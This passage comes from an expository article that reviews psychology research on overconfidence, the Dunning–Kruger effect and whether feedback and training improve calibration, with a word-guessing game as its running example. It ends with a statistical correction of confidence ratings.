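In a later paper, Gignac simulated what he considered a plausible Dunning–Kruger effect in intelligence. In the simulation, the effect reached 20 IQ points at an IQ of 55, but only 0.14% of people score that low. At an IQ of 70, a level that about 2.3% of people score at or below, it was 7 points. A real effect could therefore exist without explaining the overconfidence of a typical low scorer in an ordinary class.

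### Noticing one's own mistakes

Low scorers can overestimate themselves by more than high scorers just because they have more mistakes to overlook, as Replication Index explains. Suppose two players each fill 20 gaps and notice half of their own mistakes. One makes ten mistakes and overlooks five, so estimates 15 right answers instead of 10. The other makes four and overlooks two, so estimates 18 instead of 16. The first player's overestimate is more than twice as large, even though both are equally good at spotting their mistakes.

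In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tried to separate these possibilities. They repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies, on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 participants. They compared two models of how people might estimate their scores. Both models use people's prior beliefs about their ability and their impression of each answer. In the first, everyone is equally good at judging whether an answer is right, while in the second, this skill depends on how well they do on the test.

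Both models can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, but the second fitted the results better. This is good evidence that the weaker participants were worse at recognising which of their answers were right. Grammar is also closer to word guessing than logic is, although grammar questions usually have only one good answer.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) helps explain why low scorers might be worse at judging which of their answers are right. People solved visual puzzles, and the researchers measured how much information their confidence contained about which answers were right. Low scorers' confidence contained less information, as in the study by Jansen and colleagues. But after accounting for performance, the researchers found that low scorers used the information they had about as efficiently as everyone else, and therefore rejected the dual-burden explanation.

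The two studies are compatible. Someone who knows few words has less evidence for judging a guess, and a larger share of their right answers are lucky, so their confidence will be less informative even if they have no separate weakness in judging themselves. This gives teachers a reason to put less trust in weak students' confidence without assuming that those students are unusually bad at introspection.

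Recent work hasn't settled the disagreement. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) gave 383 students a 20-question multiple-choice English test and asked them to judge each answer. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which the researchers see as support for the dual-burden account. The result suggests that weak students overlook individual mistakes in a language test. But they might do so because they learned wrong rules that feel as familiar as right ones, rather than because they lack a general ability to judge themselves.

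On other subjects, people who know little seem to be aware of it. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a paper arguing that it may even be backwards to think that the least able are the most overconfident.

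### Overrating one's score, one's rank or one's certainty

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "overconfidence" for different things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings. Overestimation means overrating one's own score. Overplacement means overrating one's standing relative to others. Overprecision means being too sure that one's belief is accurate, whether or not the belief is flattering.

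For example, if a player gets 8 of 20 gaps right and is certain they got 5, they have underestimated their score but are too sure of that estimate. If they also think they came last when they came third from last, they have placed themselves too low.

Moore and Healy explain why overestimation and overplacement can go in opposite directions. People know their own performance imperfectly and know even less about other people's, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects a score of 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1. A player might estimate 2 for themselves and 3 for the others, overestimating their own score but wrongly believing they did worse than everyone else. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 9, they might estimate 8 for themselves and 7 for the others.

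To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table gives the average results, with overplacement corrected for how much better or worse participants really did than others.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
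|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but underestimated how they ranked against others, and they did the opposite on easy quizzes. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64. Within each quiz, however, it averaged 0.29, partly because people who estimated a high score for themselves were more likely to think they had beaten someone else.

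Overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimates are accurate, didn't reverse with difficulty. Participants stated how likely they thought each score from 0 to 10 was. The researchers used these answers to calculate a range that each person was about 90% sure contained the true score, but the ranges contained it only 73% of the time. This figure was 55% before the quiz and 86% afterwards.

These were trivia questions, but the same reasoning should apply to missing words. Players who expect to fill half the gaps in a difficult passage but fill only a fifth will probably overestimate their scores and assume that others found the passage easier. The weakest players might then estimate their rank quite accurately, because nearly everyone would place themselves near the bottom. On an easy passage, the same players would probably place themselves too high, and a researcher who used only that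 passage might conclude that they didn't know they had done badly.

A rating of a single guess can't separate overestimation from overprecision. If someone says that "hive" is 90% likely to be right and such guesses are right only 60% of the time, they have both overestimated their performance and been too sure they knew the missing word. A researcher could separate the two by asking players how likely they think each possible total score is. The average of each player's predicted scores would show whether they expected to do too well, and the spread would show whether they were too certain.

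## Can people learn to judge their guesses better?

People who see how their confidence compares with their results usually become better calibrated, often after a single round of feedback. Much of the improvement comes from raising or lowering their ratings overall. It is less clear that they get better at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones.

### Practice with word pairs

The most direct test with words dates from 1958, when Joe Adams, who had run the experiment with flashed words, and Pauline Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that participants judged 156 pairs in each of five sessions. After every session, 14 of them saw a tally of their results and their calibration curve. Thirteen of the 14 were better calibrated on the fifth day than on the first. Their discrepancy scores, which measure the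 same thing as expected calibration error, fell by 48% on average.

Six other people saw only how often they had used each rating, and their scores rose by an average of 36%. This doesn't necessarily mean that practice without feedback does harm, because averaging percentage changes exaggerates increases and understates decreases. If one person's score goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.10, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although the group is no worse than before. With only six people, a few such changes could produce much of the 36% rise, but they couldn't produce the 48% fall.

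Adams and Adams (1961), in *Realism of confidence judgments*, then tested whether the skill carries over to a new task. On the first day, eight people judged the percentage of blue dots in displays of red and blue dots. They decided whether general statements were true on the second and fourth days, and lifted weights blindfolded on the third. They received feedback on their calibration each day. On the fifth day, they judged 256 word pairs and were significantly better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback.

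Lifting weights doesn't teach people about synonyms, so the trained group had probably learned something general about using the confidence scale. But there were only 16 participants, and the test came the day after training ended.

### Better guesses or lower confidence

An overconfident person can improve their calibration by getting more answers right or by giving lower confidence ratings. In 1962, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tried both with 28 psychology students, split into two matched groups. The students looked at personality test profiles of hospital patients, decided whether each patient was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

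One group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles and got some feedback on their answers. The other group learned nothing new about the profiles. After every 50 answers, they saw their accuracy, their calibration score and their calibration curve, and Oskamp discussed with them how to improve. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Miscalibration |
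|---|---|---|---|
| In the task | 67% before, 73% after | 78% before and after | 0.17 before, 0.10 after |
| In calibration | 68% before and after | 78% before, 74% after | 0.15 before, 0.11 after |

The students who learned the rules became better calibrated without changing their confidence. In the other group, miscalibration fell by 0.04 and mean confidence by 4 points, so giving lower ratings overall could explain the whole improvement. Familiarity may also have helped, because both groups saw the same 200 profiles a second time and there was no untrained group that did the same for comparison.

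Methods meant to improve calibration can also raise accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 241 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to give evidence against each prediction and explain why it might be wrong before rating their confidence. A second group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback on their answers and confidence, then saw a summary with a calibration curve. A fourth group did none of this.

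All three methods made people more accurate than the fourth group, but only the counter-reasons and the feedback lowered expected calibration error. Ma and colleagues suggest that the methods made people think harder. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore have come from better predictions, as with Oskamp's rules. However, the counter-reasons also made the task seem more complex and mentally demanding.

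Ma and colleagues suspect that the coins, worth half a cent each, weren't motivating enough. The bet also wasn't a proper scoring rule, because anyone who was more than 50% sure could expect to win the most by staking all ten coins.

For missing words, people can probably lower their confidence ratings more easily than they can improve their guesses. Hours of practice barely improved people's next-token guesses, and no set of four rules would let them work out which word a novelist chose.

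### Telling right guesses from wrong ones

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) divide a confidence rating into two steps. A person first feels doubtful or certain, then turns that feeling into a number. People's accuracy generally rises with their ratings, so the feelings carry some information, and the main problem may be the second step. Koriat and colleagues thought training might correct it.

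If so, training should improve calibration more than discrimination. To get better at telling which guesses are wrong, a player would need to notice something new, for example that their guesses are usually wrong when a second word came to mind almost as quickly.

Experiments on perception have given conflicting results on whether feedback can teach people to judge their guesses better. Baranski and Petrusic found in 1994 that telling people after each trial whether they were right improved resolution on difficult tasks but had no effect on calibration. In two later experiments, with 518 people in total, the same kind of feedback improved calibration but did not improve resolution, even after seven days of training.

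The later result, which comes from a large sample, fits better with the idea that people mainly learn to translate their feelings into numbers. But we can't dismiss Baranski and Petrusic's result, because the tasks differed and people may learn to use new cues in some of them.

Other evidence that discrimination can improve is also disputed. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) describes an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which feedback on people's confidence judgements, rather than on their answers, improved their metacognitive accuracy. The benefit carried over from a perceptual task to a memory task, but other researchers have since criticised the findings.

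Feedback may do little when confidence rests on a misleading cue. For example, people tend to expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* reports four experiments on predictions of memory. Showing people their predictions and results for each item didn't correct this illusion, and telling them about their illusions during the task didn't reliably help either. If the ease with which "hive" comes to mind misleads readers in a similar way, they may keep trusting that ease even after seeing how often such guesses fail.

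### How far the benefit spreads and how long it lasts

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first feedback. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern, so the eight extra sessions seem to add little. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

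In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported a rare test of whether the benefit lasts. They retested some of the people trained in these experiments three months to a year later, using 500 two-option questions about geography and history. They compared them with untrained people and with eight people who had studied calibration research, including themselves.

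| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Miscalibration (squared gap) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of ratings at 100% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy at 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people were the best calibrated. They claimed certainty less often than the untrained and were right more often when they did. The last row shows the rise in mean confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy, which would be 1 for an ideal judge. Training made no reliable difference to this ratio, so the trained people still adjusted their ratings too little when the questions became easier or harder.

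Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky. They got about two thirds of the answers right both at the end of their training and on this test, so the ratings they had learned to give suited it. On a harder or easier test, they might have lost their advantage. Another weakness of the comparison is that the trained group included only people who agreed to come back, while the untrained people had answered a job listing.

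The researchers knew that most people are overconfident, and all eight of them ended up underconfident. Something similar happened to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial course. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts before and after the course on two kinds of question about city populations. When the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number, their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. When they judged statements true or false, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards.

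The analysts' gains on the two kinds of question were unrelated (a correlation of −0.06). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. If they had used only one kind of question, the course would have looked either very effective or harmful, depending on which kind they chose. They had no comparison group, but a general benefit from taking the test twice wouldn't explain why one bias shrank while the other grew.

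Part of the problem may have been that the course dealt much more with overconfidence than with underconfidence. Feedback can also raise confidence that is too low. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, 164 people did a memory task. During practice, half of them predicted their scores five times and learned after each prediction how far off they were. Before the main task, those without feedback expected to get 47% right and got 65%, while those with feedback expected 59% and got 70%.

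The typical error, in either direction, was 26 points without feedback and 16 with it. In a second experiment with 416 people, making predictions without feedback didn't help. People estimated their whole score in the same session as the training, so these results don't show whether they would judge single guesses better a month later.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used the same income predictions as Ma and colleagues and similar feedback, but its results were less encouraging. After the feedback, 53 people made 20 more predictions without help. Their expected calibration error was 0.19 both during the feedback and afterwards, their accuracy went from 62% to 60%, and 44 of them were still overconfident.

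This shows that feedback on 20 answers can leave most people overconfident, but it doesn't prove that the feedback was useless. Ma and colleagues compared trained people with untrained ones, whereas Cau and Spano compared people's later answers with their earlier ones. The earlier answers already came with feedback, so people may have learned something before the comparison began.

Few studies follow people for longer. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training research for relying on one-off tasks, which can't show whether people learned something lasting or only thought more carefully during the task. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice instead had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training,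 which took less than 30 minutes, modestly improved calibration and reduced overconfidence.

Weather forecasters provide the best evidence of what long practice can achieve. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, American forecasts of the chance of rain in 1967 and 1968 were off by only about 3 percentage points on average. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities. They had judged the chance of rain for years, and soon after each forecast they learned whether it had rained. People guessing missing words could get feedback even faster, but no experiment seems to have trained people on this task and tested them months later.

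### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A researcher who only needs accurate probabilities can leave the person untrained and correct the ratings statistically. In the 1970s, Shuford and Brown proposed fitting a straight line to a person's calibration curve and using it to convert later ratings. For Eva's 100 guesses, the line that fits best is

corrected rating = 0.745 × stated rating − 0.01

This turns her 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% into about 6%, 21%, 44% and 66%, close to her hit rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. Her Brier score on these guesses would improve from 0.203 to 0.181. She could get nearly the same result in her head by taking three quarters of her first number. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* suggests using calibration exercises to make this kind of correction. Someone who is right on only 65% of their "80%" answers can start saying 65% when they feel like saying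 80%.

The correction takes no effort from Eva. It leaves her discrimination unchanged, but most training seems to achieve about the same result. The researcher does need enough data to estimate the multiplier well. With 100 guesses, the standard error of the 0.745 multiplier is about 0.15, so the right multiplier could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. With 20 guesses, the standard error would be more than twice as large. If Eva learns to lower her ratings herself, the researcher has to fit a new line, or her ratings will be lowered twice.

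A fixed correction has the same weakness as a course that only lowers confidence. Suppose Eva moves on to an easier book, where her ratings average 60% and she gets 62% right. Her ratings are almost right on average, but the correction would lower them to 44% and make her look underconfident by 18 points. The line should therefore come from gaps like the ones it will be used on, ideally from several texts.

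Using several texts also guards against blaming the reader for the effects of an unusual author. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Gaps in one novel aren't independent. If the novelist likes rare words, sensible guesses will keep failing, and a reader who never sees the solutions can't find out. Kadane and Lichtenstein's suggestion that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced goes too far for a player who sees each solution before the next gap, because that player can notice the novelist's habits and adjust.
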